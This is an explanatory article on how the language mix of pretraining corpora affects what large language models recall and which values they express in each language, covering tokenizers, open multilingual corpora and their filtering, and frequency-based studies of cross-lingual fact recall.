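# How pretraining text in each language shapes what a language model knows and values

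## How a language model learns from text, and how languages enter into it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. English usually has by far the largest share of that text, and many languages have almost none. People ask the same model questions in all of these languages, about chemistry, local history, governments, religion and raising children, and the answers do not always agree. Researchers therefore try to work out which text an answer came from, whether someone writing in one language can access what the model learned from text in another, and whether the opinions and values in the answers change with the language of the question.

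### Predicting the next token

At each step the network takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible continuation. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its imaginary model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks one continuation from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

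Training uses the same prediction, except that the right answer is already there in the document. The model's error at that position, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the document continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text. Nobody has to label the text or write down a list of facts.

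A language model learns facts because they help it predict text. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a network that gives a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" at the end of a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* has, for practical purposes, learned who wrote the book. In another, a model may learn to associate professors with men after enough repetitions of text like "The professor said that he". Training treats the two cases alike because capturing any regularity in the text, whether factual, social or political, lowers the loss. One corpus can therefore be the source of both knowledge and values.

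Training on an English sentence about Woolf shifts the weights so that certain English tokens become more probable after certain others. The formula has no term that compares the model's answer in English with its answer in Persian. If the two answers agree, either the model also learned the fact from Persian text or something in the network made what it learned from English available in Persian.

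A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or single characters or bytes. Developers usually choose the tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In a sample full of "new" and "renew", it would soon merge "n" with "e", and then "ne" with "w". As a result, common words end up as single tokens and rare words are split into several.

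A model normally has a single vocabulary of limited size, which all its languages share. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists vocabularies from 50,257 tokens (OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019) to 262,145 (Google's Gemma 3, 2025). Tokenizers merge frequent strings into longer tokens, so a language with little text in the tokenizer's training sample gets few long tokens. On the same Hindi text, GPT-2's tokenizer covers 1.7 bytes per token and Gemma 3's covers 9.3. The share of the vocabulary given to each language also matters. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has a much smaller vocabulary than Gemma 3 but devotes a great deal of it to Chinese, and a two-megabyte Chinese sample uses some 42,000 of its tokens. When a tokenizer splits a language's text into short tokens, each training step covers less content in that language. Users also pay more for the same text and sooner fill the context window, the stretch of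 text a model can take in at once.

The vocabulary also affects how facts pass between languages. English and French both write "Paris", so training on English text about Paris also changes how the network responds to the same string in French text. Persian uses a different script and shares hardly any tokens with English. The set of vocabulary units a language uses is its token space, and two languages with no units in common have disjoint token spaces. Without shared spellings, a fact can pass between such languages only through what the network has learned about meaning.

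### From corpus to assistant

Pretraining on the corpus is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are a useful example because their developers publish the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models were first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web but also from a new collection of academic PDFs. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens meant to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, then training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to help the models handle long documents.

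A model at this point does little more than continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with suitable replies. In preference training, they show it two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and adjust its weights to favour that one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and those that earn a reward, for instance for correctly answering a mathematics problem, become more likely. Developers also do most of their deliberate work on a model's character and values during post-training. The stages overlap, however. Olmo 3's midtraining text already contains instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have learned from text written like an assistant's replies.

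The same developers release the training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A model whose training text is published and searchable is called an open-data model. Most well-known models are not open-data. Some companies release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the finished network, but do not publish the training text, so outsiders cannot look up whether it contained a given sentence.

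Jurafsky and Martin describe continued pretraining as training an existing model further on next-token prediction, with new text treated as though it came at the end of the original corpus. Developers often use it to add or strengthen a language. The Japanese model Llama-3.1-Swallow, for example, was built this way from Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers also like it because they know when the new language was introduced and how much of it was added.

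### Many languages in one network

Developers normally train a single network on a mix of documents in different languages, without building a separate part for each language. For *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), researchers trained a model of 1.7 billion weights on nine languages, drawing each sequence from English with probability 0.5 and from each of the other eight with probability 0.0625. To mirror ordinary practice, they added no parallel text (the same content in two languages).

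Some documents still link languages directly. A web page may print a sentence beside its translation, or a writer may switch languages halfway through a paragraph. Such bilingual documents are scarce, making up under 2% of the corpus examined in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). But languages are also linked inside the model, which processes all of them with the same weights, in a series of layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that the early and late layers are mostly specific to a language while the middle ones are largely shared, even in a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Shared layers make it possible, but not certain, that a fact learned in one language can be used in another. For example, the Persian spelling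 of a name must activate the same internal features as the English spelling before the model can use anything tied to those features in Persian.

Training corpora contain so much English partly because the web does. English was the content language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6% each, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Most corpora begin with snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that acknowledges a long-standing bias towards English. These proportions do not closely match the number of people who speak each language, as *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes.

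Developers then add to the imbalance. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, put English at about 40% of Common Crawl's documents and about 90% of the corpus behind Meta's Llama 2. Few companies publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated the training mix of other open-weight models by having each one generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage. English's estimated share was far higher than its share of the web. For Llama 2, where the true figures are public, the method recovers the order of the languages fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). This checks only the order, so the estimated shares are best read as rough.

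Takase and Honda also suggest why developers may add little text in languages other than English. Developers compete on tests of mathematics and reasoning, where scores depend mainly on the total amount of training, and a model can often do better by working through a problem in English. Adding a lot of Japanese or Bengali text does little to raise these scores, and many of the tests are translated from English. For some languages, the amount of text is tiny. The multilingual web corpus mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

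### Three ways to a correct answer

To study what a model knows, researchers break facts into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). They turn each triple into a question or an unfinished sentence, then either let the model complete it or compare the probabilities it gives to several candidates, such as Princeton and Berlin. They can do this with the same triple in any language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fact's frequency by counting the documents in which its subject and object both appear. This works well for a language with its own script. It is less reliable for French, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English, so English documents can be counted as well.

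Suppose a model trained on both English and Persian text correctly answers the question about Einstein when asked in Persian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed facts from Persian training text to distinguish three possible explanations. The model may have learned the fact from Persian text (direct learning). It may have learned the fact from English text and be using it in Persian (cross-lingual transfer). Or it may not have learned the fact and be relying on a shallow cue.

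A person's name can be a cue to the answer of a multiple-choice question. For example, a question might ask where a little-known poet with a Persian name was born, with Shiraz, Oslo, Lima, Nairobi and Toronto as the options. A model that only associates Persian names with Iranian cities will pick Shiraz every time. If all five options were Iranian cities, that association wouldn't help, and the model would have a one-in-five chance of being right.

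The three cases look identical from the outside, so a high score on Persian questions does not by itself show that any knowledge crossed over from English. High cross-lingual consistency, meaning that the model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, does not show this either, because the model may have learned each fact separately in each language. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. The model may lack the fact, the researchers may have used a clumsy machine translation of the question, or the model may have the fact in English but be unable to use it in Persian. A model's knowledge is compartmentalized when knowledge from one language is generally of little or no use in another.

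### Why expressed values might differ between languages

The problem is harder for values because they have no answer key. Researchers can still record the values a model expresses, which *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines as normative considerations that a response states or demonstrates. This definition leaves open whether the model holds any values. Suppose two people ask for comments on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and the first gets encouragement while the second gets a list of faults. The difference could have several quite distinct causes.

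A model may behave differently across languages because the text it learns from differs in amount and kind. If most of the text in a language is professional writing, the model may sound more professional in that language. It can also pick up opinions this way, if writers in one language mostly take one side of a dispute. Uneven post-training is another possible explanation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises both explanations in *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, and suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data.

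Anthropic also mentions conversational norms as a possible explanation. A reply that is polite in one language would be gushing in another, and a model that adjusts may be doing what a competent speaker does. This overlaps with the first explanation, because the model has to learn such norms from text. But if norms explain the difference, it may not need correcting, and researchers need to ask people who speak the language to judge whether it does.

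The remaining explanations would produce a difference in the data even if the model treated every language alike. People who write in Hindi may ask for different things from people who write in Russian, and may express different values themselves. Anthropic adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, which helps to the extent that those categories capture how the users differ. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the model the same questions in every language, but then the results depend on the translation, and a word like "duty" or "freedom" may not mean quite the same thing in another language.

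Scoring can also introduce errors. Another language model often scores the replies, and if it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as special warmth, the results will show a difference between languages that isn't in the replies. In Anthropic's study, a Claude model assigned the labels. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company tested for language bias in the labelling but could not fully rule it out.

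### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each research design eliminates only some of them.

- Inspecting an open corpus can rule out direct learning when a fact is missing from a language's text altogether, though finding the fact there does not prove that the model learned it.
- Counting how often facts occur, and comparing the counts with what the model recalls, makes direct learning implausible for a fact the model gets right despite almost never meeting it in that language, but leaves transfer and shallow cues standing.
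- Testing a finished model with the same questions in several languages can rule out most shallow cues if the wrong options are hard enough, but cannot tell direct learning from transfer as long as the training text is secret.
- Training experiments, in which researchers plant or remove facts and then train the model themselves, can rule out direct learning by construction, usually at the price of working with small models.
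- Comparing models that had more or less text in one language, with identical questions and scoring, rules out differences in what users ask, but leaves post-training as a rival wherever the developers changed that too.
- Tracing an output back to training documents can rule out post-training as the only possible source of a phrase, without proving that the documents it finds caused the answer.
- Auditing the values in a finished model's replies rules out differences in what users ask only if every language gets the same questions, and even then does not separate the effect of the text from that of post-training.
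- Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training can separate those two, because a difference that is already present in the base model cannot have originated in post-training, although it may come from assistant-style text in midtraining.

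## What open training data contain in each language

Checking whether a model could have learned a fact from Persian text requires searching that text, which is possible in only a handful of large corpora. The Allen Institute for AI built several of these for its OLMo models and filtered each one for English. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first, a mixture of three trillion tokens, and *OLMo* (2024) gives the size of the Common Crawl portion as 2.18 trillion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 3.71 of the roughly 3.9 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 came from DCLM-Baseline, an existing collection of English web pages. The corpus for Olmo 3 is Dolma 3 Mix.

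Other groups have tried to cover as many languages as they can. Nguyen and colleagues released CulturaX in 2023, and researchers have since searched its Chinese part for state media text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2 from documents that the English filter of an earlier corpus, FineWeb, had rejected, so it leaves out English. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) built the largest of these corpora, HPLT 3.0, within a European academic consortium. Apertus is a Swiss open-data model, and *Apertus* (2025) lists its training text as FineWeb2 plus English web pages, code and mathematics.

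| Corpus | Size | Languages | Share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | English by design | nearly all |
| OLMo 2 mix | 3.9 trillion tokens | English by design | nearly all |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | English by design | nearly all |
| CulturaX | 6.3 trillion tokens | 167 | under half |
| FineWeb2 | 4.9 trillion tokens (20 terabytes) | 1,868 pairs of language and script | none by design |
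| HPLT 3.0 | about 30 trillion tokens | nearly 200 | 55% |
| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens | 1,811 | about 56% |

The Apertus figure follows from the token counts its developers list for each training stage. Web text in other languages makes up about 38%, and most of the rest is code and mathematics.

Oepen and colleagues also re-counted the tokens in several corpora with a single tokenizer. English makes up 35% of HPLT 2.0, 38% of Google's MADLAD-400, and 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined. All of these corpora come from crawls of the same web, so the share of English depends heavily on which crawls the developers used and how they cleaned them.

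### From the crawl to the training mix

Open training data come from saved web pages. Oepen and colleagues started from 7.2 petabytes of them, and Ettinger and colleagues from 252.6 billion documents in 104 Common Crawl snapshots. A program strips out menus and formatting and keeps the running text. If it misreads a page's character encoding, some characters come out garbled. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that a repair tool changed at least one character in 56% of the Somali documents from HPLT 2.0. A document counts even if the tool fixed only one stray apostrophe, so most of that text was probably readable.

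Next, a fast classifier labels each document's language based on short sequences of characters. The classifier behind HPLT 3.0 had no label for Serbian in Latin letters, so it labelled most of that text as Bosnian. Speakers checked a random sample of the "Bosnian" documents and found that 66 to 75% (a 95% confidence interval) were in another language, mostly Serbian. Of the documents labelled Bosnian, 34% come from Serbian web addresses and 15% from Bosnian ones. In the Asturian data, 19 to 31% of documents were in another language, often Spanish. For most of the 23 languages checked, at most a few per cent of documents were in the wrong language.

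The classifier also attaches a confidence score to each label, and developers drop documents that score too low. The multilingual corpus mC4 used a cutoff of 0.7 for every language. Penedo and colleagues instead trained small models on text selected at different cutoffs. Models for Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8. Those for Swahili did best with a cutoff of around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. Penedo and colleagues therefore set each language's cutoff at its median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

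Small languages with a large relative have a further problem, because even a rare labelling error can fill their corpora with the relative's text. Suppose a classifier mislabels one Italian page in a thousand as Sicilian. Ten million Italian pages then produce 10,000 false Sicilian ones, and if the crawl contains only 1,000 real Sicilian pages, 91% of the "Sicilian" corpus is Italian. Penedo and colleagues report that such contamination sometimes does exceed 90%. They listed words that are common in one language and rare elsewhere. In roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than a tenth of the documents contained none of the listed words, so they removed those documents unless the web address pointed to the right language. Mislabelling is the most likely reason that FineWeb2, even after this filtering, has 3.4 gigabytes of Middle High German, a form of German that died out around 1500,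 and only 3.1 gigabytes of Swahili.

Developers then filter for quality. The usual rules are based on features such as word length, repeated phrases and punctuation at the ends of lines, with cutoffs that come from English. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so an English cutoff can remove normal text. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to find ways to reset the cutoffs for each language, but corpora that specialists built by hand for a single language sometimes still gave better results than FineWeb2.

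More ambitious filters need a trained classifier, which few languages have. In the first three of Apertus's five training stages, the developers kept the best-scoring third of the documents in 20 large languages. For every other language, including Somali, they kept a random third regardless of quality, to keep the proportions between languages the same as on the web. In the last two stages, they kept a tenth of the documents in both groups.

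The *Apertus* developers also removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores, but in only nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. The scores cover violence and bias about race, gender, religion and disability. They did not filter Russian, Arabic or Swahili text this way. If a model trained on this data expressed harsher views in Swahili than in Polish, the filter could be the reason, so the difference would be weak evidence about what Swahili speakers write.

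In Ettinger and colleagues' English pool, 67% of documents were exact duplicates, and 23% of the rest were near-duplicates. Removing duplicates can greatly change the data for small languages, because a few sites supply so much of their text. HPLT 2.0 removed duplicates only within each crawl, so many copies of the same Wikipedia pages remained. HPLT 3.0 removed them across all crawls, and the number of languages that get at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven. But Oepen and colleagues kept the old method for English, Russian and Chinese to save computing time. Those three languages retain more copies as a result, which probably inflates the 55% figure for English.

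Duplicates affect any study that uses fact frequency, since a count taken before deduplication can be several times higher than one taken after it. Some developers also restore copies after deduplication. Penedo and colleagues grouped documents by how many duplicates each had and repeated some up to ten times, favouring the groups that had lost the fewest documents to the quality filters.

The final step is to decide how much of each source to use. Olmo 3's developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used their test results to predict which mixture would do best, and avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. A similar limit would leave little room to increase a small language's share. FineWeb2 has about 570 million words of Swahili, so seven repetitions would give about four billion words, a tiny part of a 15-trillion-token training run. In Apertus,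 the share of text in languages other than English falls from 41% of the mixture in the first stage of training to 33% in the last, while the shares of code and mathematics grow.

### Scripture, news and translated pages

The open training text in small languages is often religious. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language and script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, and the Bible accounts for most of this. HPLT 3.0 covers fewer and larger languages, but up to 25 of them get more than half their documents from biblical sites. The share is 98% for Chokwe and rounds to 100% for Bemba, two Bantu languages of southern and central Africa. "Jehovah" is one of the most frequent words in the Ewe data, and "Jehovah's Witnesses" is one of the most frequent phrases in the Tswana data.

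These figures partly reflect what exists online and partly reflect how the language classifier was trained. For many languages, the only clean text available to train it was a Bible translation, so it recognises scripture more easily than casual conversation. Either way, a model trained on this text would learn nearly all its Bemba words for duty, guilt and obedience from religious writing.

In some other languages, most documents come from Wikipedia. It supplies 85% of HPLT 3.0's documents in Santali, a language of eastern India, and 76% of those in Ligurian, spoken around Genoa.

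Middle-sized languages have more news. Oepen and colleagues used a classifier to sort documents by type, and the "narrative" category, in which news reports are the most common kind, covers 84% of Nepali documents and 77% of those in Somali and in Bengali. The larger European languages have much more advertising. Persuasive text, notably product descriptions, makes up 37% of Czech documents and 32% of French ones. Spam also gets through, and the Indonesian phrase for "online gambling" appears 24 million times.

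Text in one language can also come from several countries, which matters for political questions. Among Portuguese documents, 46% come from Brazilian web addresses and 8% from addresses in Portugal. Among Russian documents, 64% come from addresses in Russia, 5% from Ukraine and 2% from Belarus. Tajik is unusual in that more of its documents come from addresses in Uzbekistan (46%) than in Tajikistan (15%). These numbers are incomplete because addresses ending in .com or .org don't identify a country.

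The amount of machine-translated text is harder to measure. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had made them, and they formed a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. Much of this text seemed to be low-quality English content translated in bulk.

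The check of HPLT 3.0 gives no newer figure for machine translation, because its readers marked "unnatural" text, a category that combines very obvious machine translation with boilerplate and lists of search terms. They marked 24 to 30% of Czech documents as unnatural, compared with 1 to 6% of Hindi documents. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another only 1%, and none of the readers would notice a fluent machine translation. The amount of machine-translated text is likely to grow, since developers now add it to training data on purpose. Oepen and colleagues themselves machine-translate good English documents to create training text for underrepresented languages.

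Translated pages make it harder to separate direct learning from cross-lingual transfer. If a model learns a fact about an American senator from a Yoruba page machine-translated from English, that counts as direct learning because the page is in Yoruba. But the topic and any opinions on the page came from someone writing in English.

### Other languages in English corpora

English corpora contain other languages by accident. The classifier used to select English text labels whole documents, so a mostly English page can keep its Spanish quotations, Russian song lyrics or Japanese vocabulary lists, and it also mislabels some documents. Blevins and Zettlemoyer called this "language contamination" in 2022, when many people were surprised that models trained on English could handle other languages. They found that non-English text could amount to hundreds of millions of tokens even when it made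 up less than 1% of a corpus, and that a model's performance in a language rose with the amount of that language in its supposedly English corpus.

Corpora have since become much larger, and so has the amount of non-English text left in them after filtering. Dolma 3 Mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web text. If one token in a thousand were not English, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, more than the 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in HPLT 3.0. Ettinger and colleagues filtered web pages and PDFs by language and took only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. But they selected code by programming language and educational value, so comments in Chinese or Portuguese may well have stayed in.

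Liu and colleagues estimated how much text Dolma, the first of the OLMo corpora, contains in each of 12 languages. For each language, they chose four very common words that occur mainly in that language and counted how often pairs of them appear. French was well represented and Ukrainian much less so, but a model trained on Dolma could answer some factual questions in all 12. When Takase and Honda tried their sampling method on a small OLMo model, the languages it wrote in ranked in roughly the same order of frequency as in Dolma (a rank correlation of 0.71). The filter had made these languages rare without removing them, and the model had learned them from the text that remained.

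For this reason, researchers can't conclude that what a model knows in Korean came from English just because its training corpus is labeled "English-only". They also have to check how much Korean the corpus contains.

### Counting strings in trillions of tokens

Searching three trillion tokens for every question would take too long, so researchers build an index first. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") provides one that lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. To count the documents that mention both France and Paris in Chinese, the program finds the lists for 法国 and 巴黎 and counts the documents on both. Liu and colleagues used WIMBD this way to estimate how often facts appear in Dolma.

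Infini-gram (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts how often an exact string of any length occurs in a corpus. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "the capital of France is" are therefore adjacent in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, then calculates the count from their positions in the list. With three trillion positions, finding each end takes only about 42 halvings. OLMoTrace, which matches a model's answer with training documents, relies on the same kind of index. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace in *One Model, Many Morals* and found that the sources of the matching text vary with the language of the answer.

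Both tools count strings without distinguishing their meanings or languages. A count of "Paris" in French text will also include English pages that contain the word. In Russian, Moscow is "Москва" as the subject of a sentence but "Москве" after "in", so an exact search for one form misses the other. Counts will therefore tend to be too high for languages that share spellings with English, and too low for languages with many word endings unless the researcher searches for every form.

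### What commercial developers disclose

For most of the models that people use, outsiders can't check what the training data contain in each language. Llama 2 is an exception, because Meta published a breakdown by language. English aside, none of the ten most common languages in Common Crawl makes up more than 0.2% of Llama 2's data. Takase and Honda note that technical reports on more recent open-weight models describe how developers built the training data but don't give detailed statistics.

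Rough estimates based on text the models wrote put English at 92% of the training data for Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Qwen 3 stands out for its share of Chinese, at 23%. Russian, German, French and Japanese each have an estimated share of no more than 2% in any of the three.

The method works less well on finished assistants. On post-trained versions of Llama 2, the rank correlation with the published figures fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Companies with closed models generally sell access only to the finished assistant, so outsiders have no good way to make even a rough estimate for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

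## Counting facts in the corpus and testing what the model recalls

With an index of the training text, researchers can count the documents from which a model could have learned a fact, then ask the model for that fact. They first used this method in English. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, applied it to arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the corpus used to train the open model GPT-J, and then gave the model multiplication problems. Its accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher on problems that started with 24 than on those that started with 23, a rarer number. The gap was 78 points between the most frequent tenth of starting numbers and the least frequent tenth. A model that had properly learned to multiply would do about equally well with common and rare numbers.

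In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the first model had answered them correctly because of those documents.

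### Twelve languages in one model

Liu and colleagues extended the method to 12 languages, using a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and its mostly English corpus, Dolma. Their 1,197 facts cover 12 relations, including 212 facts each for capitals and continents, 125 for religions, and only 35 each for birthplaces and manufacturers. They asked about every fact in all 12 languages, using questions with fixed wording, such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". They gave the model three solved examples first and counted its answer as correct if it contained the expected name.

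They repeated the test on checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps up to step 50,000, and from every 5,000 steps after that. At the last one, step 400,000, the model had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. For each language they calculated two scores:

accuracy = facts right in the language / all facts

consistency = facts right in both the language and English / facts right in at least one of the two

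If the model is tested on ten facts and gets eight right in English and three in Greek, its Greek accuracy is 3/10, or 0.30. If two of those facts are right in both languages, nine are right in at least one, so its consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. If all three facts it gets right in Greek were among the eight it gets right in English, consistency would rise to 3/8, or 0.38, the maximum without more correct answers in Greek.

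This score is narrower than cross-lingual consistency because it doesn't count cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. It also depends heavily on accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that each language's consistency closely followed its accuracy throughout training, and that almost any fact the model got right in another language was also right in English. Consistency is then roughly the language's accuracy divided by English accuracy, so the two curves have to move together. The low scores show that the model couldn't recall most of its English knowledge in languages such as Arabic, but not that it gave contradictory answers about facts it knew in both languages.

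English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and hardly improved after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off at much lower accuracy, typically before step 2,000, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. Sharing a script with English seems to matter more here than being related to it. Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, levelled off early, while Turkish, which is unrelated but uses Latin letters, kept improving.

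Liu and colleagues pooled all the languages and found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated with the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, reached 0.95 by step 30,000, and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint.

Frequency can be a weak predictor of whether a model knows a particular fact even when its correlation with the probability of recall is 0.93. The model gets each fact either right or wrong, so estimating a probability requires averaging over many facts with similar counts, which removes most of the scatter. Suppose a model recalls 30% of rare facts, 50% of moderately common ones and 70% of common ones. If the three groups are the same size and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of frequency, the averages lie on a straight line and the correlation is 1, but the correlation across individual facts is only 0.33.

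Pooling also mixes differences between facts with differences between languages. English facts have high counts and the model gets most of them right, while Arabic facts have low counts and it gets most of them wrong. The model may miss some Arabic facts because it understands Arabic questions poorly in general, which would raise the correlation even if the count of each fact made no difference. Still, Liu and colleagues found an upward trend within each language. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in over 1,000 documents, although very few Russian facts were that common.

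### Predicting recall fact by fact

To test how well a fact's frequency predicts whether the model recalls it, Liu and colleagues set a threshold for each language and predicted that the model would recall a fact if and only if it appeared in at least that many documents. They chose the thresholds that made the most predictions correct. Accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek, which they describe as much better than random guessing.

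A more demanding baseline is a rule that ignores frequency and always predicts the more common outcome in that language. The published error counts are detailed enough to make this comparison. The figures below are for the last checkpoint and exclude facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the 12 languages. This exclusion changes the thresholds and accuracies slightly.

| Language | Facts recalled | Best threshold (documents) | Threshold rule correct | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Facts recalled below the threshold |
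|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 |
| French | 60.4% | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 |
| Catalan | 40.4% | 2,506 | 60.4% | 59.6% | 359 |
| Turkish | 37.5% | 3,068 | 63.6% | 62.5% | 369 |
| Russian | 31.0% | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 |
| Chinese | 26.3% | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 |
| Ukrainian | 22.3% | 219 | 77.8% | 77.7% | 238 |
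| Korean | 20.0% | 402 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 238 |
| Japanese | 18.4% | 352 | 81.8% | 81.6% | 212 |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 |
| Greek | 16.6% | 483 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 190 |

Knowing the counts adds about five points in Spanish and two or less everywhere else. In Arabic, only one fact reaches the threshold of 3,485 documents, so the rule predicts failure almost every time. This is consistent with the upward trend. If recall rises from 10% for rare facts to 40% for common ones, failure is still the best prediction at every frequency, so a threshold can't improve accuracy. But the rule's high accuracy in languages like Arabic is therefore not evidence that frequency matters.

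The rule does worst in Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish, which all use Latin letters. Liu and colleagues suggest that these languages share so much vocabulary with English that the model can recall many of their rare facts through English, so recall differs less between common and rare facts. The table suggests a simpler reason, which is that the model recalls between 37% and 60% of the facts in these four languages, so neither success nor failure is easy to predict. In Greek it fails on five facts out of six, so predicting failure is usually right. English also uses Latin letters, but the rule does well there because the model usually succeeds. Shared vocabulary may well be one reason the model knows more in French than in Greek, but so may the larger amount of French in Dolma.

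### Rare facts that the model still gets right

The last column of the table lists facts that the model recalled even though their counts were below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer from English. These facts were concentrated in a few relations, mainly continents and religions, which have only a handful of possible answers. Languages in non-Latin scripts also had some for musical instruments and manufacturers. Latin-script languages had them in a wider range of relations, including citizenship, where country names often resemble the English ones. For example, Bulgaria is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

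For each rare fact, they also measured how similar the model's internal state at the end of the question was to its state at the end of the English version. The similarity was higher for facts the model got right than for those it got wrong. Ukrainian was an exception, with little difference between the two, perhaps because it borrows more from Russian than from English.

One weak point in the case for transfer is that the threshold for "rare" differs widely between languages. A fact that appears in 500 Arabic documents counts as rare, though the same count would be far above the threshold in French. The model could have learned such a fact directly from Arabic text. This probably applies to a minority of facts, because most facts in the non-Latin languages appear in very few documents or none.

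Guessing is harder to rule out, because a model that has learned what country names from each part of the world tend to look like can often name the right continent without knowing anything else about the country. In Arabic, accuracy was close to zero for birthplaces, where a guess would rarely succeed. This result is equally consistent with guessing and with the idea that only easy facts cross between languages. The early plateau in Arabic and Korean also suggests guessing, since by step 2,000 the model had seen only about eight billion tokens, almost all of them English.

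The evidence from similarity is also less direct than it looks. Each relation has its own question wording, and the correct rare facts come mostly from a few relations, so some of the difference in similarity may reflect how closely the wording of those questions matches the English. If closer internal states made the transfer possible, one would also expect them to appear before the facts are recalled. But by step 20,000 the model already recalled over 60% of the rare facts it eventually got right in Arabic, Greek and Korean, while the difference in similarity became clear only around step 50,000.

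### What a co-occurrence count measures

A document can mention two names without stating how they are related. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had marked as relevant. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. If counts are too high by about the same factor everywhere, accuracy still rises with the count, but a threshold of 1,000 documents may mean only a few hundred statements of the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids the problem by adding invented facts to the training text a known number of times. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, and the paper suggests that studies of natural text may find slower learning because they count many documents that never state the fact.

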